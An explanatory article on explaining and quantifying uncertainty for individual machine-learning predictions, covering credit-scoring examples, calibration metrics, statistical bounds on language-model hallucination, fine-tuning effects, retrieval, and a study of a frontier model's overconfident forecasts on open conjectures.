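# Explaining and quantifying uncertainty for individual predictions from machine learning models

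## What it means to explain one prediction and to say how sure it is

A machine learning model is a program that developers fit to past examples so that it can produce an output for a new case. A classifier outputs a category, such as "will repay" or "will default"; a regressor outputs a number, such as the price of a house; and a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, outputs text. Developers usually judge these models by their average performance, such as the share of test cases a model gets right or the typical size of its error. A person who receives a single output is more likely to ask why the model produced it and how far to trust it. Explainability research looks for the reasons behind an output, and uncertainty quantification estimates how likely the output is to be wrong.

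A woman applies for a bank loan. She has never missed a payment, but she owes a lot on her credit cards. A model uses features from her credit file (balances, past payments, the age of her accounts) to estimate how likely she is to default, and the bank refuses her.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and requested a date only if the model knew it. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

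Suppose each model is 92% accurate on its test. It could be wrong on 8% of every kind of case, or it could always be right on 84% of cases and no better than a coin toss on the other 16%. In the second situation, the applicant has no way to tell which group she is in. For the chatbot, the easy cases might be questions about capital cities, and the coin tosses might be questions about the birthdays of little-known people. An accuracy of 92% may also be less impressive than it sounds. In the American credit files that Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) studied in *Credit Scores*, 18.4% of borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on some debt within two years, so a rule that predicts repayment for everybody would be right about 82% of the time.

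A model's accuracy also doesn't show why it made a particular prediction. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a study of two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions on every data point, so their accuracy was the same. Gender influenced one model's decisions, while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history.

### Data and definitions

Developers divide their labelled cases, the ones whose true answers they already know, into sets with different uses. A bank with 10,000 old loans might fit its model to 7,000 of them, the training data. A model can fit the peculiarities of its training cases, so its performance on them tends to overstate how well it will do on new ones. The bank therefore keeps back perhaps 1,500 loans as a calibration set. If the model gave some borrowers in that set a 10% risk of default and 15% of them defaulted,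 the bank can correct the stated risk. The last 1,500 loans are the test data, which the bank uses only at the end, to measure how well the finished model performs. Albanesi and Vamossy used a stricter split, by time. They fitted and tuned their model on one quarter's records and tested it on records from eight quarters later, because a lender would have to use it that way. For a chatbot, the training data is a very large body of text, and a calibration set could be a few thousand questions with known answers.

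*Confidence* is the probability a system assigns to one of its outputs being correct. If the loan model puts the risk of default at 10%, its confidence in the output "will repay" is 90%. *Calibration* is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is correct. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days for which she gave an 80% chance of rain.

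Some systems give a range of answers instead of a single answer. This range is called a *prediction set*, and a courier's promise to deliver between two and four o'clock is an everyday example. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. If 90 out of 100 parcels arrive within their windows, coverage is 90%. Coverage can be much lower for rural addresses than it is on average, and there are limits to what any method can guarantee for each kind of case.

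Uncertainty has two sources. *Aleatoric* uncertainty remains however much data of the same kind one collects. For example, recording a million spins of a fair roulette wheel does not help a gambler predict the next one. Other kinds of data may help. Höltgen (2026) notes in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device in the 1960s that predicted roulette better than chance. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more data could reduce it. For example, a visitor unsure whether a museum opens on Mondays can read the sign on the door.

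A *distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a model was fitted or calibrated on and those it is used on. A commuter's usually reliable estimate of half an hour will be wrong on the day a bridge on the route closes. Similarly, the conventional credit score that Albanesi and Vamossy examined became somewhat worse at ranking borrowers by risk around the financial crisis of 2007–2009.

A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement generated by a language model, like the three birthdays above. Kalai and colleagues compare it to a student's bluff in a written exam, where "September 30" looks better than "sometime in autumn". The alternative is *abstention*, in which the system declines to answer or passes the case to a person when its confidence is too low.

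### Why one outcome cannot check one probability

If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain for Wednesday, Wednesday's weather cannot show whether 70% was right. A single day can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) illustrates the problem with two imaginary worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God chose half the days at random before time began and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. The rain records of the two worlds would look the same, so no quantity of such records could reveal the "true" probability for Wednesday.

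What people can check is a group. Give each case $i$ in a set of $d$ cases a predicted probability $p_i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Höltgen calls the predictions calibrated on that set if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i = \sum_{i=1}^{d} y_i .$$

The usual definition, given above for the weather forecaster, applies this test to sets of cases that all received the same probability. Under either definition, a user can learn from a calibrated set of predictions how many of the events will occur, but not which ones.

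That is often sufficient for a lender. Höltgen proves that if predictions are calibrated on every set of cases with equal stakes, the policy with the higher expected total benefit will deliver the higher total. A bank with 10,000 loans of similar size cares how many default, and hardly at all which ones, but an applicant cares only whether her own loan would be among them.

She also belongs to many groups at once. The probability of an event can change with how it is classified, and nothing about the event determines which classification to use. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that it applies to the main interpretations of probability generally, not only the one that equates probability with frequency. For example, Angelina Jolie's doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, a figure that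 Höltgen supposes came from statistics on women with the same genetic mutation. Other doctors might have grouped her differently and arrived at another number. Using every known fact about a person doesn't solve the problem, because the group then has too few people to yield a rate.

Two sound models can make very different predictions. In an invented example, a bank has records of 1,000 past borrowers, 220 of whom defaulted. Model A uses only the repayment record, and Model B uses only the level of debt.

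| Borrowers | Number | Defaults | Observed rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record, low debts | 500 | 35 | 7% | 10% | 10% |
| Clean record, high debts | 100 | 25 | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Missed payments, low debts | 100 | 25 | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Missed payments, high debts | 300 | 135 | 45% | 40% | 40% |

Model A predicts a 10% chance of default for the 600 borrowers with a clean record, and 60 of them defaulted. It predicts 40% for the other 400, and 160 of them defaulted. Model B predicts 10% for the 600 with low debts and 40% for the 400 with high debts, and the counts are again 60 and 160. Both models are perfectly calibrated on these records, and both have an average squared error of 0.15. The woman with the clean record and the large card balances gets 10% from Model A and 40% from Model B. If the bank refuses only applicants above 20%, she gets the loan under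 Model A but not under Model B.

*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that people presume a solution to the reference-class problem when they defend calibrated scores on the ground that a given score means the same thing for everyone who receives it. The table supports this objection, since Model A's 10% covers one group that defaulted at 7% and another that defaulted at 25%.

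The same pattern appears in real credit files. Of the borrowers the conventional score rated Subprime, 44% defaulted. Albanesi and Vamossy's model moved about a fifth of these borrowers up to Near Prime, and only 17% of that group defaulted.

Disagreement of this kind can be used to improve the models. Roth and colleagues show that when two models differ substantially on many people, those people include a large group for which at least one model's average prediction must be wrong. For the 100 borrowers in the table with clean records and high debts, Model A predicted 10 defaults and Model B predicted 40, but there were 25. Setting both predictions to 25% makes both models more accurate, and repeating this step soon brings them to agree on almost everyone. Roth and colleagues promise only that the models will agree, not that they will be right, and concede that the models will still differ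 on a few people. For these they suggest a panel of experts or the benefit of the doubt. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) accordingly separates estimating one individual's probability from predicting for many individuals at once, and sets out to resolve the second problem.

The procedure also requires both sides to accept the same data, which in practice they may not. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, trained 59,400 models to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and applied every one to the same 100 patients. When only the training sample changed, the middle 95% of the estimates for a patient spanned 0.22 on average with samples of 400 patients and 0.04 with samples of 10,000. When the researchers also varied the type of model, the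 way of measuring the tumour and the hospital that supplied the data, the average span at 10,000 patients was 0.39, and for one patient it reached 0.99. Yet the models as a group were good at ranking a malignant tumour above a benign one, doing so about 92 or 93 times in 100. The larger samples came from synthetic data modelled on real patients, and the study covers only one diagnosis, but the result suggests that more records of the same sort remove only part of a model's epistemic uncertainty.

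Singh and Castillo (2026), however, found in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* that similarly accurate models of reoffending agreed about individual prisoners far more often than the minimum guaranteed by worst-case theory. This may be partly because they trained all the models on a single dataset. Each application needs its own measurement of how much a person's prediction depends on the choice of model.

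A decision rule can benefit patients as a population even when the estimate for each patient is uncertain, so Barreñada and colleagues do not conclude that doctors should give up such models. They want doctors to acknowledge this uncertainty when discussing treatment with the patient.

### Three things called an explanation

Suppose the bank uses Model B and the applicant asks for an explanation. The bank could answer in three ways that are easy to confuse.

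It could report which parts of her file changed the model's estimate. Her debts raised it by 18 percentage points, from a *baseline* of 22% (the default rate of all 1,000 borrowers) to 40%. Her clean record contributed nothing, because Model B does not use it. Each feature's contribution is called its *attribution*. The attributions have to be for her case in particular. Albanesi and Vamossy calculated that amounts owed account for 49% of the total attribution in their model, but that is an average over many borrowers, and one person may be refused for entirely different reasons.

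The bank could instead give a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a change to her file that would have changed the output. With low debts, her estimate would have been 10%, and the bank would have approved the loan. This explanation shows how the model responds to a changed file, but not whether paying off her cards would make her a safer borrower.

Or it could offer evidence that the output is true. A birth certificate would settle the birthday question, regardless of how the chatbot produced its answer. No such evidence exists yet for the loan, because any default would happen in the future. The bank has only the records of similar borrowers, and 75 of the 100 most like her repaid.

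Attributions and counterfactuals describe the model, so they are judged by their *faithfulness*, which is how accurately they describe what produced the output, rather than how plausible they sound. An explanation can be faithful even when the prediction is wrong. If the card debts in her file belong to a stranger with the same name, the attribution "your debts raised your risk by 18 points" is still faithful, but the estimate is worthless. An explanation can also support a correct answer without being faithful. A chatbot may give the right date and, when asked, cite a web page that confirms it, though the page may have played no part in producing the answer.

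An explanation that faithfully describes how a model reached a wrong answer is still useful. An applicant who learns that she was refused because of recorded debts can reply that the debts are not hers. European law now relies on this use of explanations. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to CDBF's legal commentary *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation that made it possible to understand and challenge the decision. The scoring company must therefore describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. An explanation can meet that standard without showing that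 the assessment was correct.

Each question a person might ask about an output thus calls for an answer of its own kind.

| Question | Output that answers it | Refused loan (Model B) | Birthday question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it right? | A calibrated confidence, or direct evidence where there is any | A 40% risk of default, right on average for borrowers with high debts | A probability that the date is correct, or a birth certificate |
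| Which answers remain possible? | A prediction set with a stated coverage | Both "will repay" and "will default" | A list of dates |
| Why this output? | An attribution | High debts: 18 points above the baseline of 22% | The words or documents that made this date more probable |
| What could I change? | A counterfactual explanation | With low debts, 10% and an approval | A rewording or an added document that leads to a different date |

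## What curating the training data and supplying better inputs can and cannot do

Confidence scores, prediction sets and explanations all come after a model has produced its output. Most developers start earlier and try to make the output right more often. They can improve the training data, or they can give the model better information about an individual case, as the bank does when it deletes a stranger's card debts from an applicant's file. Some of these changes improve accuracy a lot, but only on average.

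For language models, the options depend on the stage of training. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the text of a very large corpus, which produces a *base model*. *Post-training* then adapts the base model to its use. One form of post-training, *fine-tuning*, continues training on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers.

### Cleaning and balancing the corpus

Language models repeat errors found in their training text, so removing false statements is an obvious step. Kalai and colleagues consider "garbage in, garbage out" too self-evident to need a formal treatment. Developers also delete duplicate documents, mainly to keep a model from overfitting to them, but this makes some facts rarer in the training data. If four of five copies of an obituary are deleted, the birthday in it appears once instead of five times. The share of facts that appear only once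 matters a great deal.

Models can also learn rare facts poorly because common ones compete with them. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a corpus that mentions Brand A's red shoes a thousand times as often as Brand B's blue ones. A model trained on it may learn to answer "red" for any shoes. To correct this, the method finds the wrong answers the model gives the highest probability and trains it to prefer the true answer to those, while continuing ordinary training on the true statements.

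They tested this on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. Qwen3-4B answered 13% correctly at the start, 30% after ordinary continued training and 38% with the new method. For Llama3-8B, ordinary continued training lowered accuracy from 24% to 13%, while the new method raised it to 50%, which still left half the answers wrong.

A perfectly even corpus is not ideal either. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies. The models learned general patterns, then stalled before they began to learn facts about individuals. Making some people appear more often than others shortened the stall, but the models then learned facts about the rarest people more slowly. Changing the mix during training gave better results than any fixed mix the researchers tested.

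### Why a base model errs on error-free data

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) asked what would happen if the training data were perfect. They analyzed *arbitrary* facts, which no rule can predict, such as a birthday or what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. They assume that every training document is true and contains at most one such fact, that the documents are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and that the model generates text without a prompt. They also assume that no unseen fact is far more probable than the other unseen facts.

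The argument starts from an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. In a collection of true statements, the share that appear exactly once estimates the probability that the next statement will be new. This is because any statement in the collection, had it come last, would have been new only if it appeared nowhere else. The share of statements that appear once is therefore also the share that would have been new had they come last.

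The other ingredient is *generation calibration*. If we group together all statements that a model generates with about the same probability, the model has generation calibration when it produces each group as often, in total, as the group occurs in the true distribution of text.

Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus appear exactly once. Then about 20% of further true birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays the corpus never gives. Nothing in the data distinguishes true statements about these people from false ones, so the model gives both much the same probability and they fall into the same groups. For those groups to appear in the model's output as often as in real text, about 20% of the birthdays it generates must be for these people. For each of them, 364 of the 365 dates are wrong, so the error rate is about 0.20 × 364/365, or 19.9%.

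Kalai and colleagues extended the result to questions and to the answer "I don't know". They define the singleton rate, sr, as the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number $N$ of all training examples. The 20% is therefore a share of statements and not of people. If a celebrity's birthday appears eight times and two strangers' birthdays appear once each, the singleton rate is 2 in 10, although two of the three people are singletons. With probability of at least 99%, the error rate of any base model satisfies

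$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta .$$

Here $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for birthdays, and $\delta$ measures how far the model is from generation calibration. The correction terms are not always small. With a singleton rate of 20% and a million training examples, the lower bound on the error rate is only 7.7%, before subtracting $\delta$. With 100 million examples it is 18.0%. Kalai and colleagues prove that the bound is nearly the best possible, because an efficient algorithm with $\delta = 0$ has an error rate of at most 19.9% plus $13/\sqrt{N}$ at the same singleton rate.

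A model that always says "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and the inequality still holds because $\delta$ is large. $\delta$ is the difference between how often the model and the training distribution produce answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/364. If "I don't know" makes up 5% of the training answers and the model produces it 100% of the time, $\delta$ is 0.95 and the right-hand side falls below zero. A model that only repeats random training statements also avoids error. All of its output consists of statements it has seen, but these make up only about 80% of new text, so $\delta$ is about 0.2, which cancels the singleton rate.

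Pretraining works against both escapes. If a model produced its high-probability statements too often or too rarely, rescaling their probabilities would bring it closer to the training text, so the training objective pushes $\delta$ towards zero, and the result therefore applies to base models. A system that answered from a fixed database, did sums on a calculator and otherwise declined would not hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues argue that finished chatbots still hallucinate partly because the usual tests reward guessing.

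The bound follows from a more general comparison between generating statements and judging them. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of errors. Give a judge a mixture that is half valid statements, drawn as in the training distribution, and half errors picked at random. Use the language model as the judge by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$. If this judge is wrong at a rate $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

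$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

The proof uses the fact that twice the judge's error rate equals the share of errors it accepts plus the share of valid statements it rejects. The model generates each accepted error with probability above $1/|E|$, so the share of errors accepted is at most the probability that the model generates an accepted error. The share of valid statements rejected is within $\delta$ of the probability that the model generates a rejected statement. That probability is the sum of the probabilities of the rejected errors and the rejected valid statements. The rejected valid statements contribute at most $|V|/|E|$, because there are at most $|V|$ of them, each with probability at most $1/|E|$. Adding the bounds on the two shares gives the inequality.

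Models can make errors for reasons other than missing facts, and better models avoid some of these errors. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts letters reliably. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic, or in facts that appear many times in the corpus, such as the titles of published articles.

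### Fewer errors through worse generation calibration

The bound subtracts miscalibration, so a model could in principle make fewer errors by becoming less calibrated in this sense. Miao and Kearns set out to do this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025; final version February 2026).

Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence by looking only at the item before it. Each training statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They varied how often statements were repeated, and as the share that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. They then held that share fixed and counted some of the training statements an extra time. Doing this for 312 of 5,000 statements halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Doing it for all 5,000 had no effect,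 because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

They also fine-tuned four small language models, two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, on synthetic biographies. The best-known result is for the smallest model, T5-Small, trained on data in which 27.65% of the facts appeared once. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training cut its hallucination rate by about 40%. For the GPT-2 models, repetition early in training lowered hallucination rates by 8–10%, while late repetition raised them. Repeating examples at both stages helped none of the four models.

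Miao and Kearns report that the method reduced hallucination significantly in 6 of 8 configurations. However, the significance test they describe compares the models' miscalibration before and after the repetition. It shows that repetition changed calibration, but not that it reduced false statements in those six configurations.

The 40% refers to biographies that the model generated freely, not to answers to specific questions. Repetition concentrates the output on statements the model has learned well, which reduces the number of doubtful ones but supplies no missing facts. When Miao and Kearns asked T5-Small for particular details about a named person, its error rate stayed roughly where it had been before the repetition, whereas without the repetition it kept falling slowly. They also warn that a model treated this way may produce the repeated facts too often.

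*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) later replicated the bigram experiment and found a smaller effect. With 200 training statements about who ate what and where, repetition gave a "modest, nonmonotonic" decrease, meaning the rate fell a little, but not steadily as more statements were repeated. The paper's main subject is differential privacy, a technique that adds noise during training so that no single example leaves much of a trace. It did not test repetition in its larger, privately trained models, so the result is a check on the bigram experiment only.

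Their main finding is that worse generation calibration does not by itself reduce hallucination. Privacy noise also distorts a model's probabilities, but it spreads them over more candidates, including false ones. When they fine-tuned GPT-J on recent Wikipedia articles about AI, an automated checker judged 37.7% of its claims correct without privacy noise and 31.6% at the strictest privacy setting.

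Generation calibration is different from the calibration of a stated confidence, although the two are easy to confuse. Miao and Kearns's informal definition describes a model whose statements rated near some probability are true at that rate, but the quantity they compute compares how often statements occur. Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday, gives all 365 dates the same probability, and outputs 3 July. A stated confidence of 1/365 would be calibrated and one of 90% would be badly wrong, but the model's generation calibration would be the same in both cases. Conversely, a database that answers only what it contains, with 100% confidence, can have perfectly calibrated confidence and very poor generation calibration. The experiments with repeated examples therefore provide no evidence about whether a model's stated confidence became more or less reliable.

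### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Fine-tuning data often contains facts that were missing from pretraining, and training a model on them can make it less accurate on facts it previously got right. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to study this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question with ten different sets of worked examples, sampled many answers, and labelled the fact unknown if none was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts.

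The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped after 5–10 passes through the data, where performance on separate questions was best, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the unknown facts did serious harm. At the early stopping point, a model trained only on unknown facts still correctly answered 96% of the questions it had known best before this training. After 50 passes, it answered only 56% of them.

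Filtering out facts the model doesn't know therefore has little downside, but filtering too much can lower accuracy. Training only on facts the model had always answered correctly gave an overall accuracy of 40.5%, compared with 43.6% from training on facts it had sometimes answered correctly.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models and tested remedies in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (April 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and held out other well-known facts as a test. Accuracy on these held-out facts reached 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When they left the unknown facts out, accuracy stayed stable.

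| Training | Final accuracy on held-out known facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | 96% | None offered |
| Known and unknown facts | 78% | 95% |
| The same, changing only the attention layers | 93% | 1% |
| The same, with self-distillation | 91% | Within 1.5 points of ordinary training |

Updating only the attention layers, which combine information from different words, taught the model the format but almost none of the new facts. *Self-distillation* keeps a copy of the model from early in fine-tuning and penalises the new version for drifting away from the copy's output probabilities. This let the model learn the new facts while its held-out accuracy fell only about 2 points from the peak. On Alpaca, a more realistic set of instructions, held-out accuracy fell 7.4 points from the peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 with self-distillation.

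New facts seem to do harm when they resemble old ones. When Kaplan and colleagues taught the model about invented places with city-like names, it began to make mistakes about real cities. Teaching it a million facts about random identifiers caused almost no forgetting.

The composition of the data matters as well as the amount. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced all the facts of one type, such as what people studied at university, with facts unknown to the model. Accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Even a few unknown facts did marked damage if the data included no known facts of the same type. Adding some known facts late in training repaired much of the damage. A developer who removes most unknown facts but leaves in one unfamiliar topic may therefore still cause errors on that topic.

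### Looking up the answer

*Retrieval* improves a model's input without changing the model. When a question arrives, a program searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the question before the model answers. For the birthday question, one page with the right date could enable a correct answer, which no amount of repetition in training would do.

Kalai and Vempala argue that consulting a database of facts can help even when it contains nothing beyond the training data, because a model has limited room for details and may not retain an article's title even if it appears many times in that data. They do not measure the effect. They also point out that models sometimes invent details when summarising a document, even when told to use only what it contains. These errors are avoidable in principle, because a program or a person can compare the summary with the document.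 Retrieval therefore makes it possible to check some claims that could not be checked before.

The remaining errors depend heavily on whether the search finds the right page. For example, a chatbot might get 30% of birthdays wrong from memory and 2% wrong when given the right page. If the search finds the right page for 80 of 100 questions, the chatbot makes an average of 1.6 errors on those and 6 on the other 20. A system that tells the user when its search found nothing could flag those 20 questions, except any for which the search returned a page about somebody else with the same name.

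### Fewer errors and the single answer

If curation and retrieval together reduce a chatbot's errors from 10 in 100 answers to 6, users benefit on average. But if all the answers sound equally confident, readers can't tell from the wording which 6 are wrong.

The strongest reply is that she may not need to. Suppose checking an answer takes one minute and always reveals the truth, while relying on a wrong answer wastes 12 minutes. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong, trusting them all wastes 120 minutes and checking them all takes 100, so she should check. If curation reduces the errors to 6, trusting them all wastes only 72 minutes, so she can stop checking. Curation has then determined what she should do with each answer without providing any information specific to that answer.

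The reply fails when errors are more serious. If she loses 50 minutes to each wrong answer, trusting all 100 answers loses her 500 minutes before curation and 300 after it. Checking them all takes 100 minutes, so she has to check everything in both cases, and curation saves her no time. A signal that placed all six remaining errors among 20 flagged answers would cut the checking to 20 minutes.

Training data might provide such a signal. The singleton rate describes a whole class of facts, but one could also count how often the corpus mentions the subject of a particular question. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025). They used the RedPajama models, whose training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) is, unusually, public. They counted how often short sequences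 of tokens from each question and answer occurred in the corpus, and checked whether the counts predicted errors.

The counts were only a weak signal of correctness. With counts taken from the question, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher count than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 60% of the time on general-knowledge questions, where guessing would give 50%. On questions about a supplied passage, the counts did no better than guessing. Even very common answers were often wrong.

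Zhang and colleagues then combined the counts with the average log-probability that the model gave to the words of its answer. They used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so random guessing would classify 50% correctly. With a simple decision tree, adding the counts raised accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1% on TriviaQA and from 71.2% to 72.8% on CoQA. On NQ-Open, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 72.7%, but a simple cut-off on the log-probability alone reached 64.2% there, and the results varied widely between runs. Some of that gain came from catching malformed outputs, where the model printed "Q:" instead of an answer.

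Counting exact matches is a crude way to measure what a corpus covers. About 21% of the four-token sequences in the NQ-Open questions appeared nowhere in the corpus's 1.3 trillion tokens, even though many were ordinary phrases, and the counts miss any fact that is worded differently in the corpus. The model's own log-probability for its answer was a better predictor than any single count, and it can be used without access to the training data.

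## Checking and correcting stated probabilities

A model's own probability for an answer can be inaccurate as a percentage even if it predicts errors better than counts from the training text do. If answers with 90% confidence are correct only 60% of the time, a user who takes the 90% literally will check too few of them.

A developer can check a model's calibration using cases that were not used in training. For each case $i$, she records the model's confidence $p_i$ and whether the output was correct ($y_i = 1$) or wrong ($y_i = 0$). She then sorts the cases into bins by confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and plots each bin's share of correct outputs against its average confidence. This plot is called a *reliability diagram*. If the model is calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the model is overconfident, and points above it mean the model is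 underconfident.

The developer can then use these cases as a calibration set, fitting a correction to them and testing it on separate data. The calibration cases have to be representative. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) warns that if there are too few of them, the resulting guarantee can be too weak to be useful in practice.

### Three measures

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the reliability diagram to one number. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ cases, with average confidence $\bar p_b$ and share correct $\bar y_b$, then

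$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\bigr| .$$

An ECE of 0.05 means that confidence and success rate differ by an average of five percentage points across bins, with larger bins counting for more. ECE does not measure whether correct outputs receive higher confidence than wrong ones.

The *Brier score* is the average squared error, on which the two loan models tied at 0.15:

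$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2 .$$

If an output has probability $q$ of being correct and the model states $p$, the expected squared error is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. This is smallest when $p = q$, so the model does best by stating the true probability. Scores with this property are called *proper scoring rules*. The remaining term, $q(1-q)$, depends on how predictable the cases are, so Brier scores from different tasks are hard to compare. A poor score also doesn't show whether the model is miscalibrated or unable to tell the cases apart.

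*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. With $n_1$ correct and $n_0$ wrong outputs,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[p_i = p_j]\Bigr).$$

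AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. It depends only on how the confidences are ranked, so dividing every confidence by ten would leave it unchanged.

### Eighty-seven open conjectures

Forecasts can be very poorly calibrated and still rank problems fairly well. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics that studies curved spaces with differential equations. The model had to state its probability of resolving each conjecture and choose only those where that probability was at least 50%. It then worked on them for about three weeks. Every solution had to include a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, although some of these proofs assume geometric facts without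 proving them.

The researchers dropped eight problems that already had solutions and five that were badly stated on the list. The model had "solved" two of those five only because the wording left out a condition. It solved nine of the remaining 87.

| Stated confidence | Problems | Mean confidence | Success rate | Expected solutions | Actual solutions | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 22.05 | 2 | 20.05 |
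| 60–69% | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 11.80 | 1 | 10.80 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 12.31 | 3 | 9.31 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 6.60 | 3 | 3.60 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

The excess in each row is the number of problems times the gap between confidence and success rate. The excesses total 44.66, and dividing by the 87 problems gives an ECE of 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that comes from saying 50% every time. AUROC was 0.714, which means that the model gave the solved problem higher confidence in the equivalent of about 501 of the 9 × 78 = 702 possible pairs of a solved and an unsolved problem.

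A forecaster who said 10.3% for every conjecture would be perfectly calibrated in hindsight, with an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.103 × 0.897, or about 0.093. But the AUROC would be 0.5, and a mathematician deciding which problem to try next would learn nothing from the forecasts. The model's confidence offered some help with that decision, since the model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70.

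Replacing each stated confidence with the success rate of its band would again give an ECE of 0 and lower the Brier score to about 0.083. Most of the original 0.351 therefore came from miscalibration. Sorting the predictions into bands improved the score only slightly over the constant forecaster's 0.093, and even that small gain overstates the model's performance, because the rates are scored on the same nine successes used to set them.

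The model was clearly overconfident, since Khaitan and colleagues give a 95% interval of 5.5% to 18.5% for its success rate, far below its average stated probability of 61.7%. The evidence that it ranked the problems well is much weaker. Five of the nine solutions came from two families of linked problems. When the researchers resampled related problems together, using all 92 that were still open at the time of the forecasts, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes 0.5, the value expected from guessing. They also didn't hold effort equal across problems, so the model may have done better on the problems it rated highest partly because it spent more effort on them. And since the model chose the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or more, the results cannot show how it would behave at lower confidence, let alone how other models or fields would compare.

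### What a low ECE can hide

The choice of bins matters less than usual in that study because the model was overconfident in every bin, so merging bins would not change the ECE. In other cases, the choice can greatly change the ECE. For example, if 75 of 100 outputs with 55% confidence are correct, but only 55 of 100 outputs with 75% confidence are, separate bins give an ECE of 0.20. A single bin from 50% to 80% gives an ECE of 0, because the average confidence and the share correct are both 65%.

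Narrow bins, by contrast, can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated on a small test set, because each bin holds few predictions. A model that assigns heads a 50% probability on every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated, but in a bin of 10 tosses the observed share of heads will differ from 50% by about 12 percentage points on average. In a bin of 1,000 tosses, the average difference is 1.3 points. ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, so chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel out.

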